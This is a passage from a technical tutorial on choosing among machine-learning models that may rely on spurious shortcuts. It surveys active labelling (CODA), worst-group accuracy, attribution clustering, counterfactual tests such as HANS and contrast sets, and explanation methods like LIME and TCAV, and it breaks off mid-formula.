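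With many candidates, it is less obvious which disagreements to label. CODA, the method that Kay and colleagues propose, starts from the provisional labels described earlier, which follow the candidates' combined predictions. It uses them to estimate a confusion matrix for each candidate, a table of how often the candidate predicts each class when a given class is correct. It then repeats four steps:

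1. From the confusion matrices, compute the probability that each candidate is the most accurate.
2. For each unlabelled example, calculate how much its label would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best.
3. Ask a person to label the example with the largest expected reduction.
4. Update every candidate's confusion matrix with the new label.

The expected reduction for an example *x* is

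$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(P_{\text{best}}) - \sum_{c} \pi(c \mid x)\, H(P^{c}_{\text{best}}).$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one candidate is certain to be best. *P*<sub>best</sub> is the current set of probabilities, *P*<sup>c</sup><sub>best</sub> is what that set would become if the label were *c*, and π(*c* | *x*) is the estimated probability of that label. The value is usually high when the leading candidates disagree on an example, and it is low when all candidates agree.

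Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with more than 3,500 models in total. It found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels over half the time, and fewer than 100 labels over 80% of the time. These numbers are lower than the 620 labels in the earlier example partly because CODA only has to return a good model, and a large pool may contain several.

The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the chosen model was than the best one, averaged over the first 100 labels. The figures are recalculated from the published totals. "Most disputed" means labelling the example on which the candidates' combined prediction is most uncertain.

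| Task | Random labels | Most disputed | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs, after training on paintings | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| FMoW satellite images | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| iWildCam camera traps | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| PACS | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 1.4 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 3.7 | 1.7 | 22.3 |

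CODA had the best result of six methods on 18 of the 26 tasks, but did worse than random labelling on four. Kay and colleagues attribute the failures on CivilComments and CoLA to unequal class sizes combined with models that strongly favour one class. CODA treated the classes as more equal in size than they were. On CoLA, after about 70 labels, it chose a model that gave every sentence the same answer.

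The CODA paper does not explain the Camelyon17 result. One possible cause is that many candidates make the same mistakes there, so CODA starts from misleading provisional labels. If most candidates rely on the background, the first labels collected are needed to correct their shared mistakes.

Always labelling the most disputed example beat random labelling on only 12 of the 26 tasks, so the argument for labelling disagreements between two models does not directly apply to a large pool of models. A random sample of two models' disagreements represents every case in which their answers differ, but the examples on which a large pool disagrees most may all be of one unusual kind. A cautious developer could use CODA or a similar method to narrow the pool to two or three models, then compare those on a random sample of their disagreements.

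### Worst-group accuracy and its hidden label cost

All these methods aim for the highest overall accuracy on the target data. A developer may prefer to select by worst-group accuracy if they don't know how common each group will be in use, or if they need the model to work for every group. For the bird classifiers, the groups are the four combinations of bird and background.

Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can lead to different choices. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists results for hair colour in CelebA, where gender is the spurious feature. Standard training reaches 95.1% average accuracy and 62.6% worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to groups with high loss, reaches 91.4% and 89.0%. Choosing by average accuracy would select standard training, which is 3.7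 points more accurate overall but 26.4 points less accurate in the worst group.

Computing worst-group accuracy requires two labels per example, one for the class and one for the spurious feature, so the developer must already know which feature to worry about. If a group is rare, the developer also has to label many examples to find enough of its members. In the Waterbirds training set, 56 of 4,795 photographs show a water bird on land. A random sample of 200 photographs would contain about two of these, and finding 50 would require labeling about 4,300.

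Labelling the examples on which models disagree can help here too. In the first bird case, the background conflicts with the label in 5% of the validation photographs, but in 32% of those on which the shape and background models disagree. If the spurious feature, such as which hospital took an image, is easy to find in existing records, the developer can instead sample the same number of examples from each group.

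With only two labeled examples from a group, a model can only score 0%, 50% or 100% on that group. A model whose true accuracy on the group is 50% gets both right a quarter of the time. Among 20 such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets every example right is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. With ten examples, that chance is about 2%. A model with 90% accuracy on the group still misses at least one of two examples 19% of the time. Real candidates tend to share errors, which makes a lucky perfect score less likely among 20 of them, but a large search over settings can easily produce hundreds of candidates.

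### What happens with two examples per group

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested this situation by building data sets of 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of images, so each of the two minority groups had eight training and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, only one group was this small. A fifth collection, of microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept its natural imbalance.

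For each data set, they trained a ResNet-18 image classifier and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. They measured its accuracy on each group in a separate test set, which was much larger than the validation set for every collection except the follicles. Balanced accuracy is the average over the groups, and chance is 50%. The table covers the symmetric versions and the follicles.

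| Task | Spurious feature | Validation accuracy | Balanced test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling (CelebA) | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Tumour (Camelyon17) | Colour cast of each hospital | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
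| Follicle stage | Follicle size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

The tumour classifier had the highest validation accuracy of the five but was close to chance on the balanced test. The models did better when the spurious feature was harder to detect, as with gender. The asymmetric versions also had smaller gaps, such as 92.0% against 68.1% for the squares.

Group labels would have exposed some of these models even with two images per minority group. Balanced accuracy on the validation set was 49.7% for the squares and 48.0% for smiling, both close to the test results. But it was 75.0% for the tumour classifier, about 20 points too high, because the model classified both images correctly in one minority group and neither in the other.

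Choosing among many models was harder. Delzer and Bender applied several methods for correcting the biased classifiers and chose each method's settings by balanced accuracy on the validation set. One method, P-ClArC, estimates the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the spurious feature and removes it at a chosen layer. On the asymmetric hair-colour data, removing the direction at layer 1 gave the highest validation accuracy, but removing it at layer 6 gave the highest test accuracy. On the follicle data, the selected model reached 76.6% on the test set, but would have reached 81.1% if the direction had been estimated differently and all other settings kept the same.

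Another method, RR-ClArC, trains the network to be less sensitive to the same direction. On the symmetric squares it scored 79.6% with true group labels and 86.8% with automatically generated ones, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. The automatic labels were slightly worse, so their higher score suggests that luck in selection played a large part. Two images can represent a group of simple squares much better than a group of faces, and validation and test scores did follow the same general trend for the squares. Choosing the highest validation score therefore still tended to find one of the better models.

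Methods with few settings suffered less, since a smaller search has fewer chances to produce a lucky score. Delzer and Bender suggest this is one reason Group DRO's results were more consistent. If the minority groups are tiny and a developer can't get more labels, it may be better to compare a few candidates that differ for a good reason than hundreds from a grid search.

The most successful correction method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), did not use group labels. It changes each image just enough to reverse the classifier's answer, then asks a teacher whether the class has changed. If only the watermark has changed, the teacher says no. Delzer and Bender decided how long to train using feedback accuracy, the share of changed images on which the teacher agrees with the classifier. CFKD had the highest balanced test accuracy on six of the nine data sets, including 94.5% on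 the symmetric squares, but gave no improvement on asymmetric Camelyon17.

Those results show that a selection score can work without group labels, but it still needs a teacher that can do the task. In the experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, which a developer with a biased data set would not have. A person would have to judge the images instead, and this setup has four of them for each training and validation image. All the experiments also used one network design and one spurious feature at a time.

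### Group labels from attribution maps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) tries to find the groups without anyone labelling each image. It assumes that a model produces similar attribution maps for images it classifies in the same way. If a classifier uses the watermark in some images and the mouth in others, the maps should form two clusters. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image, either over its pixels or over the activations of an inner layer.
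2. Measure how similar each pair of maps is, and link each map to its nearest neighbours.
3. Use the main patterns in this network of links to place each image in a space with few dimensions, where similar maps lie close together.
4. Find the clusters, look at images from each, and give all the images in a cluster the same label for the suspected feature.

A person therefore labels a few clusters instead of thousands of images. Maps from inner layers can also separate features that occupy the same pixels, such as texture and colour.

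Delzer and Bender obtained usable labels for five of their nine data sets. For the squares, where the spurious feature was background brightness, the labels were nearly perfect. In the symmetric smiling data, SpRAy put 30 images into a minority group that should have had 10, and only 20% of those 30 belonged there. It produced no usable labels for either version of the hair-colour data.

The clusters sometimes followed an unintended feature. In Camelyon17, a few images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and SpRAy grouped those images together instead of separating the hospitals by colour. In the hair-colour data, it often grouped portraits by background colour. These features may be real shortcuts that the developer would want to know about, but clusters based on them don't help to compute accuracy by gender.

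The method also took much more manual work than its description suggests. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the images and outlined clusters by hand. They had to try many layers and settings, and they could recognise a good result because they already knew the spurious feature. A developer who didn't know that feature might not have found the same clusters.

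Wrong group labels then harmed model selection. On the symmetric smiling data, RR-ClArC's 20 highest-scoring models varied widely in test accuracy, but validation scores based on SpRAy labels did not reflect this. The selected model reached 57.0%, although another of the 20 came close to the 68.7% that the method reached with true labels. On the follicles, selection with SpRAy labels was little better than picking at random, and the selected model reached 68.8%, below the uncorrected classifier's 72.5%.

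SpRAy's clusters reflect how one model classifies the images, which makes them harder to use for comparing candidates. Groups found with a model that relies on the background may not include those on which a different candidate fails. The developer should fix one set of groups before scoring the candidates, preferably after examining maps from several of them.

### Other substitutes for group labels

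The simplest substitute is worst-class accuracy, a model's accuracy on the class where it does worst, which needs only class labels. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark study of changes in the mix of groups, uses it when the spurious feature is unlabelled. It also cites a drop of more than 20% in worst-group test accuracy when developers select by average validation accuracy instead.

Worst-class accuracy helps when the errors fall mainly in a small class. Suppose a validation set has 900 land birds and 100 water birds, and 40 of the water birds are on land. A model that gets only those 40 wrong is 96% accurate overall but 60% accurate on water birds. A second model is 94% accurate on both classes. Choosing by worst-class accuracy selects the second model, even though its average accuracy is lower.

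Choosing by worst-class accuracy doesn't help in the first bird case, where both classes are the same size and the background is equally misleading for each. The background model has 95% accuracy on both classes and the shape model has 90%, so we would still choose the background model, just as we would by average accuracy.

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) used worst-class accuracy to select models when group labels were unavailable. Its training method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. These results show that selecting by worst-class accuracy can find good models, but not how much worse it is than selecting with group labels.

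Their tables do allow one such comparison for a different method, BAM, which selects the model with the smallest difference in accuracy between classes when group labels are unavailable. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BAM reached 70.8% worst-group accuracy without group labels and 71.2% with them. On CivilComments it reached 79.3% either way. The difference in class accuracy was therefore a good substitute for group labels on these two data sets, at least for BAM.

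Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for minority examples by flagging every training image whose predicted class changes when the image is blurred. A fully trained network can classify most water birds by the water behind them, which is still recognisable after blurring. But the network has to memorise the few water birds on land from finer details, which blurring destroys.

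On Waterbirds, this flagged about 70% of the images in each minority group, compared with 7.3% and 3.5% in the majority groups. But the majority groups are so much larger that only 169 of the 462 flagged images came from a minority group. Using the flags to rebalance training raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while using true group labels gave 85.8%. These results come from one data set and one random seed.

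Kumar did not use the flags to choose between models, and they would be less suitable for that. A model that got every majority image right and every minority image wrong would score 63% on the flagged images. The explanation for why the test works also depends on memorisation, so the test may not find minority groups among validation images, which the network did not train on. A developer could look for these groups with a network trained on the validation images, but nobody has shown that this works for choosing between models.

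### Methods that use group labels only at the end

Many training methods are described as not needing group labels, although their developers use them to choose the final model. Just Train Twice (JTT), for example, trains one network, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Neither round uses group labels, but JTT's reported results depend on a validation set that has them. Kumar points out that developers of such methods must decide when to stop the first round, and usually use group-labelled validation data to do so.

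Lee and colleagues show how much this matters. The table compares worst-group test accuracy when developers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy and when they chose them by average accuracy. Only the first method needs group labels. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased network and uses its errors to reweight the training examples for a second network.

| Data set | Method | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by worst-group accuracy |
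|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | DivDis | 81.0% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% |
| CelebA | DivDis | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| CelebA | JTT | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| CelebA | LfF | 24.4% | 77.2% |

Without group labels for selection, JTT loses 24.2 points on Waterbirds and 40.5 on CelebA, while DivDis loses much less. On CelebA, DivDis's 55.0% is the best of the three results when developers select models by average accuracy, but the worst when they select by worst-group accuracy. The better method therefore depends on whether the developer has group labels for validation.

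Published comparisons can obscure how a method used group labels. Ye and colleagues list LfF among the methods that use no group labels even for validation, with worst-group accuracies of 78.0% and 77.2%. But Lee and colleagues report the same figures for LfF with settings chosen using worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. Ye and colleagues also list deep feature reweighting (DFR) as using group labels only for validation, although DFR retrains the network's last layer on half of the group-labelled validation set. A developer without group labels should look for results where the final model was also chosen without them.

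## Tests built from knowledge of the task

Sometimes a shortcut is linked to the label in every available data set. A developer who suspects that shortcut can still make or collect examples that break the link. The table shows three ways to do this for the bird classifiers.

| Construction | Example | Correct label | Shape model | Background model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the suspected feature | Move a duck from a lake to a meadow | Stays the same | Keeps its answer | Changes its answer |
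| Change the core feature | Replace the duck with a sparrow but keep the lake | Changes | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer |
| Collect cases where the shortcut fails | Find ducks on lawns and sparrows by ponds | Varies | Usually right | Wrong |

Changing only the background isn't enough to test a model. As with the validation set of ducks on lawns, a model that calls every photograph a water bird passes, and so does one that relies on the photographer's watermark. Both fail when a sparrow replaces the duck.

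### Changing the suspected feature

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut out the main object in each photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In one version the background came from another photograph of the same class, and in another from a photograph of a random class. The background gap is a model's accuracy on the same-class version minus its accuracy on the random-class version.

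| Network | ImageNet | Nine classes, unedited | Same-class background | Random background | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b0 | 77.2% | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 points |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |

The two networks differ by only 0.4 points in accuracy on ImageNet, but misleading backgrounds lower EfficientNet-b0's accuracy about twice as much as the other network's. The larger drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because the test has 450 photographs per class.

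The same-class version controls for the effect of editing the images. ResNet-50 loses 13.9 points of accuracy when objects are placed on another background of the same class. If Xiao and colleagues had compared the unedited photographs with the random-background versions, they would have put the model's reliance on backgrounds at 19.9 points instead of 6.0.

A network with a small gap can still use backgrounds. When Xiao and colleagues covered the object with pieces of background, ResNet-50 classified 17.8% of images correctly and EfficientNet-b0 11.9%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. ResNet-50 therefore gets more information from a background alone, but its smaller gap shows that a wrong background misleads it less when the object is visible. The gap is the better guide for choosing a model if the images will normally contain an object to classify.

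### The spurious score

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, needed models with known shortcuts for a study of whether people can find them. They measured reliance with a spurious score:

$$S_j = P\big(f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

Here *x* is an input without the suspected feature, *x*<sup>+</sup> is the same input with the feature added, *f* gives the model's predicted class, and *j* is the class that the feature appeared with in training. The score is the share of inputs that move into class *j* when the developer adds the feature, counting only inputs that the model had put in another class.

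Suppose the task is to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and a hospital's tag appeared mainly on X-rays of children before puberty. A developer pastes the tag onto 50 X-rays that lack it.

| Candidate | Already in the pre-puberty class | In other classes | Move when tagged | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 36 | 36/40 = 0.90 |
| B | 12 | 38 | 3 | 3/38 = 0.08 |

Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for any feature they tested, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all of them. By those cut-offs, candidate A is spurious and candidate B is normal with respect to the tag. If the developer counted all 50 X-rays, B would score 0.30, mostly because of images it had already put in that class. The developer can calculate the score without correct labels but needs a way to add the tag.

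The score misses reliance that is too weak to change the answer. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use a graded measure instead:

$$\Delta = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{-}).$$

Here *x*<sup>−</sup> is the image with the suspected feature removed, *c* is the class predicted for the original image, and *z<sub>c</sub>* is that class's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Suppose removing the background lowers this logit from 4.0 to 2.5, while the next-highest logit stays at 1.0. The predicted class stays the same, but Δ is 1.5. Logits can have different scales in different models, so changes in probability are easier to compare across candidates.

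### Changing the core feature

A contrast set is a small group of test inputs that differ slightly from one original example and usually have a different correct label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made such sets for ten language data sets. They changed one film review's correct label from negative to positive by keeping most of the wording but saying that the film connected deeply with its audience instead of failing to connect.

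A model's consistency score is the share of sets in which it gets the original example and all its edited versions right. If each set has one original and one edit with opposite labels, a model that ignores the edited words gives both the same answer, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0%.

On film reviews, a BERT model's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the edited reviews, with a consistency of 77.8%. People's accuracy only went from 94.3% to 93.9%, so the edits had not made the task harder. On Quoref, which asks whom or what a passage refers to, the model's score fell by 15.1 points and people's fell by 6.8, so some of the model's loss probably came from harder or less clear questions rather than from a shortcut.

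Most edits took an expert one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 examples. Edits to grammatical parse trees took about 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a data set's designers write the edits without looking at any model's answers. This also matters when choosing among candidate models, because edits aimed at one model's mistakes would unfairly disadvantage it.

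### Collecting cases where the shortcut fails

MultiNLI (MNLI) is a training set for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails, or implies, another (the hypothesis). In 2,419 MNLI training examples, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and 2,158 of these examples are labeled "entailment". A model that always answers "entailment" in these cases is therefore right in 89% of them. The 261 exceptions make up 0.07% of the training data, so an ordinary validation set of 9,800 examples would contain only six or seven.

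McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS that contains thousands of such exceptions. It targets three shortcuts:

| The model assumes that a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
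| Any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that a model would not fail merely because that use of the verb was missing from its training data. They also chose nouns that could plausibly perform or undergo each action, so that a model could not succeed by picking the more plausible sentence.

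The shortcuts give the right answer on half of the HANS test cases, those labeled entailment, and the wrong answer on the other half. The four models tested on HANS in 2019 were almost always right on the first half, but most scored below 10% on the second. Crowd workers scored 75% on the first half and 77% on the second, so their errors did not follow the shortcuts. A model that always follows the shortcuts averages 50%, the same as guessing, so developers should look at the two halves separately.

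HANS can also distinguish models that score about the same on ordinary validation data. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI validation data, and any two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. But on the HANS word-overlap cases where the right answer is "non-entailment", their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On sentence pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%.

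A developer with these 100 copies could use HANS to reject the ones that rely most on word overlap. The best copy would still do little better than guessing on the overlap cases, so the developer would also need to look for candidates outside this set.

### How newer models do

Newer models often do better on HANS, but not always. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) compared BERT with OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024). BERT scored 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS. It answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the HANS pairs, so it got about 97% of the entailment cases right and only 7% of the others. GPT-4o, with no training on the task, scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. But Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, scored only 52.3% on HANS in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

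Reasoning before answering can also reduce reliance on a shortcut. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests models on sentences with nested clauses. A model can use general knowledge to guess who did what in the plausible sentences, but it has to follow the grammar in the implausible ones. At complexity level 6, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on easy questions by 48.9 points for implausible sentences and 13.7 for plausible ones. On hard questions, it raised accuracy from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible sentences and from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible ones. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences, so reasoning does not reduce reliance on this shortcut in every model.

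Models that work with images did much worse on a test of the same kind. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar subjects, for example by adding a leg to a bird or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, then asked o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to count the legs or stripes. All five models got every question about the unaltered images right, but averaged 17.05% on the altered ones. About 76% of their answers matched the familiar number or fact. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, which suggests that the surroundings helped trigger the familiar answer. These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not reflect how today's best models perform.

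### Rules of thumb about which features to prefer

Developers may want a general rule instead of a separate test for every task. The best-known rule is to prefer image models that rely on shape over texture. It comes from an experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, tended to identify these images by texture, while people identified them by shape.

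Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several faults in that experiment. The texture covered the background as well as the object, and it included colours and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed the images to reduce texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% in the shuffled condition, and a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%. However, the smoothing didn't remove all the texture. A nearly identical filter left about half of the measured texture, so the 80% figure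 may understate how much the network uses texture.

Models for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, medical models on colour, and satellite-image models more on texture. If a satellite classifier has to tell wheat fields from pasture and both are rectangular, texture is the core feature, and a developer who prefers the model that relies on shape picks the wrong one. Burgert and colleagues also cite a warning that pushing medical models towards shape may be counterproductive.

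Replacing the rule with "prefer colour in medical images" would be no safer. The tumour classifiers described earlier failed because they relied on each hospital's colour cast.

The model with better pretraining is not always the better choice. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared BERT with RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive pretraining. On HANS, RoBERTa scored 74.5% and BERT 52.4%. But on a task of detecting toxic comments, where mentions of a demographic group are a spurious feature, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7% and BERT's was 59.0%. A developer who chose RoBERTa because of its HANS score would get the slightly worse model for moderating comments.

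### Tests written by other models

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method, uses language models both to suggest shortcuts and to write the tests:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false, for example whether the hypothesis contains "never".
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.
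3. A screening test keeps the patterns whose associated label the classifier predicts too often, even where that label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label.
5. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the meaning still supports the label. Rejected edits go back to GPT-4o with feedback.
6. The developer measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

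BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests on MNLI, and RoBERTa relied on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by ten, yet neither model relied on it. A strong correlation in the data is therefore a reason to test whether a model uses a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the model does.

In an audit of 100 edits that passed the label check, 94 had kept the correct label. If an edit changes the correct label, a model that rightly changes its answer appears to have relied on the removed pattern, so a difference of a few points between candidates may come from faulty edits. On a deliberately difficult set of examples on which people often disagree, Qwen3-32B matched the majority's label only 80.3% of the time.

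Edits meant to change the label are harder to automate because, as Gardner and colleagues point out, generating them automatically usually requires a model that can already do the task. Vo and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing changes that are easy to check. They drew altered flags and game boards with code, so they knew the correct count in advance. For the animals and logos, they used image models to make the changes, and people reviewed every picture. The reviewers kept pictures of 91 of the original 100 animals.

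### Artefacts and replacement shortcuts

Even an edit with the right label can change something other than its target. Ravuru and Srivastava note that rewriting a sentence to remove one pattern can't hold everything else fixed, so the measured effect may overstate reliance on that pattern. Wang and Lu discard image pairs with visible editing marks, but a network may also be affected by marks that people don't notice. A control edit, such as swapping in a same-class background, helps because it leaves similar marks without changing the suspected feature.

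Deleting part of an input can also push a model toward its most common answer. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed nouns or verbs from language-inference questions to test whether models could still answer them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 all kept part of their above-chance accuracy. But for one model, deleting the nouns raised the share of questions that received its most common answer from 38% to 65%. Based on raw accuracy, a model could appear to keep only 22% of its above-chance performance, compared with 49% after correcting for this bias. Accuracy that remains after the deletion doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, because the remaining words may still justify the answer.

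Training a model to pass a test can replace one shortcut with another. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the MNLI training data, and most models then did very well on HANS. In a further experiment, when they left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences whose correct label was "entailment", probably because all the passive sentences in the added data were labeled "non-entailment".

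A model can score higher on the test while doing worse on the task. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning along with the text. Its HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording and made the model answer "non-entailment" more often, which helps on HANS cases designed to draw a wrong answer of "entailment". A developer who chose between the two versions by HANS score alone would pick the one that is 16 points worse on the ordinary examples in MNLI.

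Testing several shortcuts together can reveal some cases where a model avoids one shortcut but relies more on another. In UrbanCars, an image dataset that Wang and Lu use, both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car, so a developer can check whether a candidate model that ignores the background relies more on the object.

No such test covers a shortcut that nobody suspects. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, because they can show that a model is wrong near an example but can't confirm that it is right everywhere nearby. Records about how the data were collected can suggest further features to test. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) investigated more than 100 recorded features of breast MRI scans and their patients. For each feature they could use, they built training and validation sets in which the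 feature had one value for images with tumours and another for images without, then tested the trained networks on data without that link.

When the scanner's magnetic field strength was correlated with the label, two networks reached 99% validation accuracy but only 52% and 55% test accuracy. Ethnicity, menopause status and type of surgery had much weaker effects, with test accuracies of 69% to 77%. People can't tell the two field strengths apart by looking at the images, so a developer would have to find this shortcut in the scanner records.

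## Inspecting explanations with an expert

A developer can only test for a shortcut that someone already suspects. An expert who sees which features each candidate model relies on may notice a shortcut nobody had thought of, and can do this with ordinary validation data.

### The procedure

The steps below mostly follow Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME.

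1. Choose a small set of examples and use it for every candidate.
2. Compute the same kind of explanation for each candidate on each example.
3. Hide the candidates' names and accuracy figures, and show their explanations side by side in random order.
4. Ask someone who knows the subject to mark every feature that should not affect the answer, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray.
5. For each candidate, count the predictions that would change without the marked features, and prefer the candidate with the lowest count.

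The choice of examples matters because an expert has time for only a few. Ribeiro and colleagues pick them by coverage. They explain every example by computer, then look for a set *V* that maximises

$$c(V) = \sum_j I_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{feature } j \text{ appears in an explanation in } V], \qquad I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}.$$

*W<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight of feature *j* in the explanation of example *i*, so *I<sub>j</sub>* is high for features that matter in many examples. The algorithm adds examples one at a time, choosing whichever raises *c* most, which avoids showing the expert the same features repeatedly. To compare two classifiers, it alternates between their explanations.

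An expert who inspects explanations for randomly chosen documents can miss a common shortcut. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' data sets, the word "Posting" reveals the label and occurs in 22% of the training documents. A random sample of six documents would not include the word about 23% of the time.

### What the explanations show

LIME estimates how much each part of one input contributed to one prediction. For a photograph, it divides the image into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model *g* to the results by minimising

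$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2.$$

Here *z* is an altered copy, *f(z)* is the real model's probability for the class, and *π(z)* gives more weight to copies close to the original. The explanation consists of the patches with the largest weights in *g*. For text, LIME removes words instead of patches.

Suppose a photograph of a duck has only two patches, the bird and the water. The table gives each candidate's probability for "water bird".

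| Copy | Shape model | Background model |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and water visible | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Only the bird visible | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Only the water visible | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Neither visible | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| **Weight of the bird patch** | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| **Weight of the water patch** | 0.02 | 0.65 |

An expert who sees these weights would mark the water as untrustworthy and reject the background model. LIME works with any classifier because it needs only the model's outputs. In 2016, an explanation took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for an image network. But LIME can't express every reason for a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no set of image patches can explain why a model calls sepia photographs "retro".

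Gradient attribution methods produce attribution maps, which score each pixel using the input gradient. This gradient, also used in the diversity penalties described earlier, measures how strongly a small change in a pixel would affect the output. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network.

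TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tests a concept that the expert names. For the concept "water", the expert collects photographs of water, perhaps 30, and some random photographs. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets using the activations in one layer of the network, and the direction that separates them becomes the concept vector **v**. For each photograph *x* of a water bird, TCAV then calculates

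$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot \mathbf{v},$$

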